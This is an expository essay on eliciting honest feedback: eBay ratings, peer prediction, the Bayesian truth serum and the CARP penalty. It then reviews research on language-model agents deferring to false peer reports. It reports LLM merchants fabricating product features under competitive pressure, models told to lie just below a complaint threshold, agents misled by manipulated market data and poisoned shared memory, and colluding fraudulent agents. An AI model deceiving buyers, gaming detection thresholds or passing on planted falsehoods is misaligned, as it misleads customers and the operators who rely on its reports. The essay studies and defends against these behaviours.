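eBay added anonymous star ratings of sellers in May 2007, but retaliation continued. In May 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings. Complaining was now safer, so one might expect more complaints. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, did find more negative ratings at first, mostly for sales made before the change. But Hui and colleagues found that negative ratings then fell by 50%, low star ratings by 19% and formal disputes by 17%. The drop in disputes suggests that buyers really were getting better service.

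The two teams disagree about why. Klein and colleagues followed about 15,000 users and found that average star ratings rose by 0.06 from 4.71, with no increase in the number of sellers leaving. They conclude that sellers improved their behavior. Hui and colleagues attribute 49–77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or selling less. They object that Klein and colleagues chose their users a year before the reform, which favored established sellers that were unlikely to leave. Part of the disagreement is about what to count, since counting only the sellers that leave misses bad sellers that stay but sell less.

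The reform also gave buyers more leverage. Sellers can still leave only positive ratings for buyers, according to eBay's *Leaving feedback for buyers*. eBay's *Feedback policy* gives the example of a buyer who threatens to leave a negative rating unless the seller adds a free memory card and case to a camera. eBay removes such ratings when it can identify them.

Even without the threat of retaliation, many buyers don't make the effort to leave feedback. eBay reports that only about one in three does. Since September 2025, it has automatically given US sellers a positive rating if tracking shows that a package arrived on time and the buyer has neither rated the sale nor reported a problem. An agent should treat these automatic ratings as evidence about delivery, since a seller can receive one even when the buyer disliked the goods but said nothing.

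### Paying a rater for predicting another rater

If a marketplace can eventually check a report, it can pay the rater for accuracy. Often it can't check, and can only compare the report with those of other raters.

Paying raters to agree with each other can reward them for hiding bad experiences. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a good product satisfies 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%, and the two kinds are equally common. An unsatisfied buyer should still expect a 54% chance that the next buyer will be satisfied. If the marketplace pays for agreement, the unsatisfied buyer will therefore do better by claiming to be satisfied.

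Their alternative, *peer prediction*, pays a rater according to how well its report predicts another rater's report:

1. A buyer reports whether it was satisfied.
2. The marketplace calculates how likely a second buyer, the *reference rater*, is to report satisfaction, given the first buyer's report.
3. The marketplace compares this probability with the reference rater's actual report and pays the first buyer accordingly.

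One suitable payment is the *logarithmic score*, the natural logarithm of the probability the marketplace assigned to the reference rater's report. The score is at most zero, and it is higher when that probability is higher. A rater maximizes its average score when the marketplace uses the rater's own probabilities. Scoring rules with this property are called *strictly proper*. The rater doesn't have to calculate anything, because an honest report leads the marketplace to the right probabilities.

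#### A worked case

Suppose the pump supplier is equally likely to be good or bad. A good supplier satisfies 80% of its buyers and a bad one 20%. A satisfied buyer should conclude that the supplier is good with a probability of 80%, so the chance that another buyer is satisfied is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. For an unsatisfied buyer the chance is 32%. The scores are therefore:

| Buyer's report | Reference rater reports "satisfied" | Reference rater reports "unsatisfied" |
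|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" | ln 0.68 = −0.39 | ln 0.32 = −1.14 |
| "Unsatisfied" | ln 0.32 = −1.14 | ln 0.68 = −0.39 |

If the reference rater is honest, a satisfied buyer that tells the truth earns 0.68 × (−0.39) + 0.32 × (−1.14), or −0.63 on average. If it lies, the two probabilities swap and it earns −0.90 on average. The same holds for an unsatisfied buyer. Truth-telling is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning no buyer can gain by changing its report while the others stay honest.

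When scores can be negative, the marketplace can avoid negative pay by adding a fixed amount to every score. It can also make each point worth more or less money. Neither change affects which report pays best.

Buyers will inspect only if points are worth enough. A buyer that reports without inspecting earns −0.76 points on average, so inspecting adds only about 0.14 points. If an inspection costs $5, a point has to be worth at least $37.

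Getting a rival to report honestly can take much larger payments. If a buyer would gain $1,000 by reporting a good delivery as bad, each point of its score has to be worth about $3,700 to keep it honest. An honest buyer's pay would then vary by almost $2,800 depending on a single reference rater's report. Miller and colleagues suggest averaging the scores against several reference raters, which reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it.

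Peer prediction also requires the marketplace to know roughly how common good suppliers are and how often they satisfy buyers. It can estimate both from past ratings. But a satisfied buyer who knows that its reference rater is unusually hard to please may earn more by reporting "unsatisfied". Miller and colleagues would let raters report such knowledge separately, but this works only if the marketplace is designed to ask for it.

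### When every rater says "satisfied"

Suppose every buyer always reports "satisfied", whatever it received. Each earns −0.39, which is better than the −0.63 that honest buyers average, and nobody has to inspect anything. If one buyer instead reports a bad delivery, it earns −1.14, so always reporting "satisfied" is also an equilibrium. Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms* points out that buyers could even settle on always reporting the opposite of what they observed. In this case that pays exactly as well as honesty.

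Miller and colleagues suggest three defenses against collusion. First, the marketplace can balance its budget by subtracting another rater's score from each rater's pay. If every rater praises the product, each then earns exactly zero, which is also what honest raters earn on average. But buyers that agree on a report without inspecting the product save the cost of inspection, so they are still better off than honest ones. Second, the marketplace can pick reference raters at random after the reports are in, which makes it harder for two raters to collude but doesn't help if every buyer follows the same simple rule. Third, the marketplace can look for suspicious patterns and send an outside expert to inspect the product. This is more promising because the expert's report doesn't depend on what the raters agreed to say.

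Deliberati suggests that one participant known to be scrupulously honest may be enough to make everyone expect the truth. That would work if the marketplace compared everyone's reports with this participant's. The suggestion is less convincing if the honest participant is only one of many possible reference raters. In the pump case, when the other raters always say "satisfied", an unsatisfied buyer should tell the truth only if its reference rater has at least a 74% chance of being honest.

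#### Comparing reports on several suppliers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* is one of several recent works that build on later versions of peer prediction. These versions include *multi-task* mechanisms, which use reports on several suppliers to make it unprofitable for agents to agree without conveying information.

In a simple version, two buyers both rate one supplier, and each also rates a supplier that the other hasn't rated. They each gain a point if their ratings of the shared supplier match, and lose a point if their ratings of the two other suppliers match. With the same odds as before, honest buyers' ratings match 68% of the time for the shared supplier and 50% of the time for the others, so each buyer gains 0.18 points on average. Buyers that always say "satisfied" match in both comparisons every time, so they gain nothing overall.

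This scheme rewards buyers for agreeing about something specific to the supplier, which may not be its quality. Suppose all buyers praised suppliers whose names begin with A to M and criticized the rest. They would always agree about the shared supplier and, if half of all suppliers fall in each group, agree about the others half the time. They would earn 0.50 points without checking what they had bought. Buyers are unlikely to adopt this rule by accident, but they might well all base their reports on the supplier's own website.

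#### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, works even if the marketplace doesn't know the odds in advance. Each buyer gives its own rating and predicts how many others will give each rating. A buyer earns a bonus if its rating is more common than the buyers predicted, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions.

The method works because a buyer's own experience affects what it expects of others. Suppose many buyers rate a good supplier. The 80% who are satisfied predict that 68% of buyers will be, and the other 20% predict 32%. Prelec's average of these predictions (a geometric mean) is about 58%. The actual share of satisfied buyers is higher, so a "satisfied" rating earns ln(0.80 / 0.58), or about 0.31. An "unsatisfied" rating earns −0.62. If the supplier is bad, the two scores are swapped. A satisfied buyer thinks there is an 80% chance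 that the supplier is good, so it expects to earn about 0.13 by reporting truthfully and −0.43 by lying.

The guarantee requires many raters who would draw the same conclusions from the same experience, so the method suits a popular product better than a supplier with six customers.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. The method scores a model's answer by how much that answer helps another model predict a third participant's answer. It is meant to evaluate models that may be more capable than their supervisors, without a reliable answer key.

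### When a seller chooses whom to cheat

Peer prediction assumes that one buyer's experience helps predict another's. This assumption is reasonable for a program that treats all requests alike, but a supplier can take care over one order and neglect the next. If it cheats only customers it considers unimportant, their experiences may not help predict anyone else's.

Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, design a system that relies on repeat customers. After each sale, the marketplace first gives the seller a chance to admit failure and refund the buyer. Only if the seller claims to have provided good service does the marketplace ask the buyer whether that is true. If the buyer disagrees, one of them must be lying, so the marketplace penalizes both, the seller with a bad rating and the buyer with a small fine.

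In the best equilibrium, the seller always makes an effort and admits occasional accidents, because it would otherwise lose a valuable customer. But the fine also makes honest buyers reluctant to complain, much as retaliation did on eBay. A buyer with no good alternative may tolerate some cheating and report that nothing went wrong.

Jurca and Faltings show that two things limit such false reports. One is the price of a trustworthy alternative. Suppose a successful order is worth $12,500 to the purchasing agent, its current supplier charges $10,000, and a completely reliable supplier charges $11,000. Staying with the current supplier saves the agent $1,000 per order, so it should switch if that supplier fails without a refund on more than 8% of its orders.

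The other limit is the buyer's own reputation. If the buyer complains every time it is cheated, despite the fines, the supplier eventually learns that cheating this buyer always leads to a bad rating and stops. The buyer will find this worthwhile if the fines cost less than the cheating it would otherwise have to accept. This only works for a buyer that will return, such as an agent that buys pumps every month.

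### Penalizing merchants from complaints alone

Sellers also report on their own goods. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace where language-model merchants write product listings and can invent features such as "fully waterproof". The marketplace is never told which features are real. It receives only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers make by mistake.

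Instructing the merchants to list only genuine features had little effect. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the features they added were still false, depending on the model. Of the six wordings tested, only a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and penalties helped much, and only with two of the four models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Those two still fabricated 48% and 43% of their additions.

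These figures partly reflect contradictory instructions. One version of the competitive prompt made beating competitors the merchants' only objective, and another instructed them to ignore generic disclaimers. An owner who writes such a prompt is not really asking for honesty. The models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may respond differently.

#### The penalty formula

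Yang and colleagues' mechanism, *CARP* (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty), lowers a merchant's reputation after each round of sales by

*P* = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ).

- *D* is the complaint rate, the share of buyers who complained.
- τ is the complaint rate that the marketplace forgives. In the experiments, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake and τ was 7.5%.
- max(0, *D* − τ) is the excess above that level. A merchant with fewer complaints pays no penalty.
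- *r* is the merchant's current reputation, from 0 to 1, which it sees as zero to five stars.
- λ sets how much more severe the penalty is for merchants with good reputations. It was about 3.6 in the experiments.
- *c* sets the overall severity.

Suppose *c* is 1 and 17.5% of a merchant's buyers complain, which is 10 points above the forgiven level. A five-star merchant loses 0.1 × (1 + 3.6) = 0.46, or 2.3 stars. A merchant with two and a half stars loses 1.4 stars. Each then recovers a fixed fraction of its missing reputation every round.

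Without τ, mistaken complaints would lower honest merchants' reputations. If *c* is 1 and merchants recover 10% of their missing reputation per round, a flat penalty on a 5% complaint rate would leave an honest merchant stuck at two and a half stars. In the simulations, honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under the beta reputation system and 89% under CARP without τ.

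Small merchants may fare worse. A merchant with 20 honest sales in a round has about a 26% chance of getting at least two mistaken complaints, a complaint rate of 10% or more.

#### What the marketplace has to assume

CARP works without information about whether any particular claim is true, but it relies on an assumption about how likely deceived buyers are to complain. It includes the factor 1 + λ*r* because buyers are less likely to question a trusted merchant. A λ of 3.6 assumes that a deceived buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a merchant with no stars as about one with five. Complaints alone aren't enough to estimate this ratio, because the marketplace has no record of which buyers a merchant deceived. Yang and colleagues set the ratio in advance and leave estimating it from audits to future work.

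To set τ, the marketplace takes the merchants with the fewest complaints and assumes that those complaints are mistaken. This works if nearly honest merchants are the largest group, which is doubtful in a market where most merchants fabricate most of what they add. Yang and colleagues suggest using a smaller group of merchants when lying is widespread, or using the rate of mistaken complaints directly if the marketplace already knows it.

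A merchant could also try to lie just enough to stay below τ. Yang and colleagues calculate that a merchant who did this perfectly would mislead about 2% of buyers under the original assumptions, and about 9% if only 30% of deceived buyers complained. When they told language models to try it, the models lied too much and lost their reputations. The method fails when deceived buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones, because complaints then carry almost no information.

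#### Did the penalty make merchants honest?

Lower reputations protected buyers by reducing the sales of merchants that lied. Getting the merchants to stop lying was harder. Yang and colleagues added a reflection step called SPARC, which sends a merchant a note only after its reputation falls. The note says that whatever the merchant changed in its last listing is hurting it and tells it to reverse that change, without mentioning honesty. In a second version, a reminder stays in place for the rest of the run.

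They compared four groups of merchants:

| Group | Penalty for lying | Added text | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | None | Baseline |
| B | None | Neutral note about format and workflow | Almost none |
| C | CARP | The same neutral note | Almost none |
| D | CARP | SPARC with lasting reminder | 17 to 62 percentage points lower than B |

Groups A and B could lie freely, because their reputations stayed high whatever they wrote. In group C, the penalty alone barely changed what merchants wrote. They could see their stars falling but didn't connect this with their false claims. In group D, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 points for the two models that lied most, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without the lasting reminder, merchants began fabricating again whenever their reputations recovered.

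The experiment doesn't settle whether the merchants became honest out of self-interest, as Yang and colleagues conclude, or out of obedience. SPARC gives the merchant a note telling it to undo its last change, and a merchant that simply follows instructions would do so too. To separate the two explanations, they would need to give the same note to merchants whose reputations had not fallen. Explaining in every round how false claims lead to lost sales left fabrication near 50%, so a general explanation was much less effective than a specific order after a loss.

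The distinction matters for a real marketplace, which sets the penalties but usually doesn't control the merchants' prompts. It could include the note in its messages to them, but the merchants' owners could tell them to ignore it.

CARP also treats false complaints as honest mistakes, although a rival could file them on purpose. Suppose an honest five-star merchant has 200 orders and 10 mistaken complaints. If *c* is 1, a rival could lower the merchant's rating by a full star by placing 16 more orders under different names and complaining about all of them. The same attack would do less damage to a merchant with fewer stars, so under CARP rivals have the most reason to attack the merchants that buyers trust most.

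## How agents built on language models respond to false reports

A program that uses the beta formula reads only the counts in an advisor's report, so the advisor's wording has no effect. A purchasing agent built on a language model reads the whole report, and nobody programmed its strategy for doubting what it reads. How much it trusts a report depends on its training, its owner's instructions and everything else in the conversation, including the report's wording.

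Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment how skeptical such an agent is. Many have borrowed a method from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who showed in 1951 that people often abandon a correct judgment when a group unanimously contradicts them. In their version, a language model answers a question, sees what several other agents (its *peers*) supposedly answered, and answers again. Switching to the peers' answer is called *conformity*.

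### When peers agree on a wrong answer

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, ran this test on 23 models that anyone can download, released between 2023 and 2026. They scripted the peers' answers. The questions came from MMLU, from GPQA (hard science questions) and from SimpleQA (factual questions with no options to choose from). The table gives the share of a model's correct answers that it dropped for the peers' wrong one:

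| What the peers said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most gave a wrong answer, one the right one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| All four gave the same wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, with great certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| The same, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Models gave up more correct answers when more of their peers were wrong. Peers that sounded certain were less persuasive in at least 21 of the 23 models, while peers that gave a short reason were slightly more persuasive. Some of the abandoned answers had been lucky guesses. But among answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer, four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

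Models varied widely around these averages, with conformity rates on MMLU ranging from 1.8% to 83.7%. More accurate models conformed less, but size didn't predict conformity. The link with accuracy was even stronger across subjects, with models conforming less on the subjects they answered more accurately. They were easiest to mislead about things they couldn't check. This is a problem for the purchasing agent, which asks for advice because it can't see the supplier's warehouse.

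Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, gave one agent the opinions of five peers, each with a reason, and had it make the final decision. They instructed some of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on questions about race and ethnicity from BBQ, a test for stereotypes. Each question comes with a short text, which states the answer in half of the questions and doesn't give enough information in the other half, where the right answer is "unknown". GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024, and o4-mini is a 2025 model that reasons before it answers.

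| Deciding agent | Text | No wrong peers | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | States the answer | 99.2% | 97.5% | 79.2% | 51.6% |
| o4-mini | States the answer | 99.5% | 98.8% | 88.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o | Leaves it open | 99.0% | 98.7% | 88.2% | 23.7% |
| o4-mini | Leaves it open | 99.0% | 98.6% | 66.8% | 27.8% |

Two wrong peers out of five did almost no harm, but a wrong majority did a lot, even when the text contained the answer. Some of this may be because the deciding agent was following its instructions, which asked it to combine all the agents' views into one conclusion. An agent that passes on the unanimous view of five peers is arguably doing that. Both models are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would defer to wrong peers.

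The length and style of a wrong peer's argument also affected accuracy. Qwen2.5 14B, a mid-sized open model, scored about 10 points lower on BBQ questions whose text stated the answer when a single wrong peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. Appeals to expertise or logic also lowered its accuracy on a harder version of MMLU but had no extra effect on the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, so an agent that follows arguments better can apparently be more easily misled by bad ones.

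A less accurate model can still influence others. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed photographs of plants. Grok-4.20 was one of the less accurate of the three and changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, yet Qwen-VL cited Grok's reasoning for 324 changes of verdict. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models that reason at length hold their initial beliefs more firmly, but become far more persuasive when other agents can read that reasoning.

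### Rejecting true reports

An agent that never changed its mind would get a perfect score on a test with only wrong peers. Hussain and Nielbo therefore also took the questions that each model had got wrong and had the peers unanimously give the right answer. Without any special instructions, the two error rates were:

| Questions | Gave up a correct answer when peers were wrong | Failed to adopt the correct answer when peers were right |
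|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25.1% | 40.4% |
| GPQA | 58.9% | 30.0% |
| SimpleQA | 82.2% | 5.7% |

(The middle column is higher than the earlier figures because it includes models that moved to some third answer or gave none.)

A model can reasonably rely more on its peers when it has less knowledge of its own, but on SimpleQA the models accepted wrong answers from peers almost as readily as correct ones.

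Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured how often four small open models abandoned correct answers and fixed wrong ones when each was given six scripted peers. With a mixed panel as the baseline, the models lost 15.6% of their correct answers and fixed 32.7% of their wrong ones. Six wrong peers raised the losses to 62.9%, while six correct peers raised the fixes only to 51.5%.

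The title's claim rests on an uneven comparison between the 47-point and 19-point increases. In the mixed panel, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The correct answer therefore already had the most support, so some of the correction had happened with the mixed panel, before the model saw unanimous peers. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder.

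The models differed sharply in how they responded to unanimous peers. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its correct answers when its peers all gave a wrong one, and accepted 98.2% of corrections when they all gave the right one. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% and accepted 5.0%. Qwen behaved much like van Ditmarsch's revising receiver and Gemma like the skeptical one, although nobody chose either strategy. Replacing an agent's model may therefore change how skeptical the agent is, even if its instructions stay the same.

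### Labels, track records and Bayes' rule

Ideally, an agent would believe a source in proportion to its record. Suppose the purchasing agent is 90% sure that a supplier is solvent, but an advisor says it isn't. The advisor is right 80% of the time, for solvent and insolvent suppliers alike. Under Bayes' rule, the agent divides its odds of 9 to 1 by 4, which leaves it 69% sure. An agent that ignored the advisor would stay at 90%, and one that relied only on the advisor would drop to 20%. A researcher could test a language model by stating such a record, varying it, and comparing the model's answers with the calculation.

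In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models the answers of seven peers who were all wrong. With no labels, the models conformed 13.3% of the time. The researchers then assigned each model to "Group Blue". Conformity rose to 16.4% when the peers were also in Group Blue and fell to 4.2% when they were in "Group Green". The groups had no meaning, so the labels should have made no difference. Trusting Group Green less helped the models only because these peers were always wrong. A model that discounts false reports because of a group label would presumably discount true reports from that group as well.

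Averaged over several kinds of group, conformity was 16.7% when a majority from the model's own group gave a wrong answer, and rose to 21.4% when a peer from the other group was added who gave the correct answer. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, an unlabeled dissenter reduced conformity. The group labels may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and questions.

Job titles made both errors more common in Qu and colleagues' mixed panel. When one peer had a title such as "team leader", the models lost 20.6% of their correct answers instead of 15.6%, and fixed 30.4% of their wrong ones instead of 32.7%. When titled and untitled peers disagreed, the models moved toward the titled side as it grew, whether it was right or wrong. The prompt gave no track record to suggest that the titled peers knew more, although deferring to a research director may be sensible if directors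 usually do.

Other studies compare models' belief updates with Bayes' rule for evidence in general. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that the belief changes of larger and more capable models correlated more strongly with the changes the rule requires. Correlation doesn't measure whether a model moves by the right amount, however, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a perfect correlation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updating was roughly Bayesian but deteriorated over long interactions, which is a concern for an agent that negotiates with a supplier for weeks.

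In one example in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior belief saw new evidence and gave a probability of 0.51, as if it had no prior. Formally combining its prior with the evidence gave 0.74. The *AutoDiscovery* system therefore asks the model for the prior and the evidence separately and combines them itself. A purchasing agent could similarly use the language model to extract the claim from an advisor's letter, while an ordinary program kept the advisor's record and did the arithmetic. The letter's style would then affect only how the model read the letter, not how much weight the letter got.

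An agent can depart from Bayes' rule without doing any harm. For example, one that is 75% sure when it should be 69% sure may still place the right order. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) proposes measuring the departure and the harm separately, by comparing a model first with a Bayesian calculation on the same evidence, and then with a Bayesian agent that chooses its own experiments.

### How a false claim spreads

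An agent that believes a false report may repeat it to others in good faith. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) had three agents debate questions of common sense, moral judgment and fact. None of the agents was trying to deceive, but some had read a false passage that pointed to a wrong answer. When an agent worked alone, such a passage lowered its accuracy by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant passages typically lowered it by at most 6 points.

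The researchers compared each debate with a vote among three agents that answered independently, with as many of them misinformed as in the debate. The comparison matters because two well-informed agents can outvote a misinformed one without any discussion.

When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others. When two or three agents were misinformed, debate was better than the vote by up to 24 points for GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, but it helped Llama-3.3-70B only on some tasks.

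Discussion could help even when all three agents had read the same falsehood, because agents didn't always believe what they read. In the debates with one misinformed agent, that agent opened with the intended wrong answer only 30% to 64% of the time. When all three have read the passage, one of them may still start with the right answer and persuade the others.

The misinformed agents caused 0.17 to 0.53 switches per debate, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 for a well-informed peer, because they disagreed with their peers much more often and so had more chances to win someone over. When a well-informed agent disagreed with a misinformed one, it was no more likely to adopt that agent's answer than any other dissenter's. A filter that flags unusually persuasive messages would therefore probably miss misinformed agents.

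#### False data in memory

A false claim might do lasting damage if an agent stores it and relies on it later. *Sell Me This Stock* tested this in 23-turn conversations in which eight language models gave financial advice. Each conversation ran twice, once with accurate market data and once with manipulated data. With the manipulated data, the agents recommended investments unsuited to the client's risk tolerance in 65% to 99% of turns. A standard measure of recommendation quality hardly changed, so an operator who watched only that measure would have missed the problem.

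Manipulating only the current turn's data still produced 95% of the unsuitable recommendations, so wiping the agent's memory between turns would have done little to prevent them.

That experiment tested single agents, and a memory shared by several could be more dangerous. If one purchasing agent wrote "supplier insolvent" in a company-wide file and a second copied the conclusion, a third might count the same claim twice. If the agents recorded the source of each entry, a program could use de Kleer's method to withdraw the claim. An attacker could also gain the other agents' trust before adding false entries. Zhang and colleagues, who designed MiniRep, cite work in which agents did this to their peers.

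### The cost of telling an agent to be skeptical

The cheapest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Hussain and Nielbo tested several and measured the change in both directions, in percentage points:

| What they added | MMLU: correct answers kept | MMLU: corrections accepted | GPQA: correct answers kept | GPQA: corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dissenting peer with another wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
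| An instruction to reflect on the answer | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| An instruction to switch only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| An instruction to reason step by step first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

The first three prompts made the models less willing to accept corrections, as did two others from earlier research. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the third specifically to avoid this, but it failed. They attribute this to the model having only its own answer and its peers' unsupported claims to judge from. An instruction can make the model favor one or the other, but can't help it tell whether a peer is right.

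On MMLU, reflection saves 7.9 of every 100 correct answers but loses 15.3 of every 100 possible corrections. It therefore improves accuracy only if the model is right in more than 66% of its disagreements with unanimous peers, counting only those in which one side is right. A strong model among weak peers might meet that condition, but a purchasing agent that knows less than its advisors would not.

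Qu and colleagues also found that asking models to reflect and then revise made them less willing to change their answers in general.

Becker and colleagues got a better result from a one-sentence warning that the information might be unreliable. It recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the debaters settled the question by voting, with no significant loss when the information was true. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent can compare the content of a passage with what it knows, which it can't do with a bare statement like "the answer is C". The test was also easier, because a group can vote correctly even if one member wrongly rejects a true passage. With only 98 to 183 questions per task, a small loss could also have gone undetected. Hussain and Nielbo's figures are therefore safer to rely on for a receiver that decides alone.

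### Giving the agent something to check

Reasoning step by step was the one addition that sometimes reduced both errors. Hussain and Nielbo split the MMLU subjects into those where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, and those where it has to remember it:

| Subjects | Correct answers kept, without and with reasoning | Corrections accepted, without and with reasoning |
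|---|---|---|
| Can work it out | 70.7% → 77.9% | 62.9% → 72.5% |
| Must remember it | 76.3% → 77.1% | 57.9% → 56.7% |

Reasoning helped when it gave the model evidence that didn't come from its peers. On GPQA, where these models rarely reach the right answer, it only made them less likely to change their answers. (Hussain and Nielbo grouped the subjects after seeing the pattern, but a rater who didn't know about the study grouped 56 of the 57 the same way.) Reasoning can show the purchasing agent that an invoice doesn't add up, but not how many pumps are in a warehouse.

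For facts like that, the agent needs outside evidence, such as a courier's tracking data. Hussain and Nielbo expect looking things up to reduce both errors where reasoning can't, but they didn't test this. The evidence must also be independent of the report. In *Sell Me This Stock*, asking agents to check their own work failed because they checked it against the same manipulated data.

A different check, against what the model had learned in training, flagged the manipulation in 99% to 100% of turns on one leading model, but the overall suitability of the model's recommendations didn't improve. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' marketplace similarly went on inventing features after they saw their ratings fall. Because a model may not act on a warning in its prompt, it would be safer for an ordinary program to hold the order until someone resolves the discrepancy.

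#### Answering before the discussion

Agents can also answer independently before they see one another's views, but this helps only if the system uses those first answers. Qu and colleagues tested models that had already answered alone and could still see their answers in the conversation. When all six peers were wrong, the models abandoned most of their correct answers.

A system could take its vote before any discussion, as in Becker and colleagues' comparison. *Free-MAD* (2025) lets the agents debate but bases the decision on their answers from every round, not just the last. A simple count of those answers can still pick the wrong one. If two of three agents start with the right answer and the third then persuades them both to switch, the wrong answer gets four votes over the two rounds and the right one gets two. *Free-MAD* uses a scoring rule instead, and any such rule has to treat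 a change of answer as a sign either that the agent learned something or that it gave in.

#### Labeling origins and mixing models

Labels that show where a report came from can keep a receiver from counting one rumor five times. But Soffer and colleagues' results suggest that a language model may respond to the label itself, even when it is only a color. It would be better for a program to use the labels, for example by merging five copies of a report into one before the model reads it. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren et al. (2026) also proposed warning labels on suspicious content, along with monitoring and information sharing, to counter fraud by groups of agents on social platforms. They observed that malicious agents could adapt to such measures.

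Agents built on different models are less likely to all share a mistake, and may be harder to persuade. Ko and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on difficult exam questions fell to 22.6% with three wrong peers running on Qwen2.5 14B, and to 25.2% when the peers ran on GPT-4o, which is generally the more capable model. Peers from the same family may sound more convincing. In Soffer and colleagues' tests, 10 of 12 models conformed more to a majority from their own family, although the average effect wasn't statistically significant.

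Debate between models of unequal ability can also lower accuracy. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, this happened even when the stronger models were in the majority, because agents often abandoned correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning. An owner who wants several models' opinions on a supplier can avoid this by collecting their answers separately and comparing them.
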